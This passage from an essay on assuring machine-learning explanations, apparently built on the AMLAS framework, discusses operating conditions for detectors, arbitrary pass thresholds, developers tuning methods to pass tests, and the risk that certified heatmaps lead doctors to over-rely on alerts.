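The argument also needs to state the conditions it covers. In another AMLAS example, developers assume that a pedestrian detector will work only in daylight, so the car monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. If all the edited video is from daytime, the claim about crossings also applies only to daylight. When the detector is updated, engineers need to run the edited video again, which takes little work because they already have it. They should also add new drives, since developers may have tuned the update to the old ones.

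### Three objections

Critics can fairly object that the competence envelope's passing score for explanations has no clear connection to harm. A distance of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between two attribution profiles, and nobody knows how many patients or pedestrians a difference that large would harm. AMLAS similarly notes that proven robustness to small pixel changes means little until somebody translates it into something like a steering angle.

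The worked examples partly avoid the problem by defining failure as an event, such as an alert that persists after the software's stated cause is gone, or a delay in braking. The 1% limit is still a choice. AMLAS suggests deriving acceptance criteria from the performance of an existing system, from established standards or from people who understand the setting. A manufacturer could also show doctors heatmaps with known proportions of errors and find the point at which their decisions get worse. Until somebody does this, any threshold for a clinical heatmap will be partly arbitrary.

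Another objection is that developers will design explanations to pass the test. For example, they could choose an easy test, train the network to produce attractive heatmaps, or keep trying until they pass. A method that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-case test, but about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts on fresh cases. An auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts there were. AMLAS requires developers to keep verification data away from the team that builds the model, and suggests separate teams or organizations for more critical systems. The same rule should cover the edited videos, replacement signals and planted shortcuts. This would make cheating harder, but developers who know the standard will still favor methods that suit its tests.

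The hardest objection is that a certificate could make people rely on the software too much. Ward and Habli cite work showing that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead users, partly because several quite different explanations can match a model equally well. A doctor who sees the words "verified explanation" may also believe that somebody has verified the diagnosis. The standard could forbid such labels on the doctor's screen and reserve the certificate for regulators and hospital buyers. If a manufacturer wants to show doctors the label, the user study should include it and enough wrong alerts to reveal whether doctors become less critical.

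A short study may not reveal what happens after doctors have seen hundreds of correct alerts with convincing heatmaps. The manufacturer would have to keep checking after release, for example by comparing how often doctors dismiss alerts that a later ECG confirms with how often they dismiss alerts that it refutes. If doctors become worse at rejecting false alerts, the manufacturer can withdraw the heatmap and leave the monitor in use, provided the alerts still meet their own requirements.
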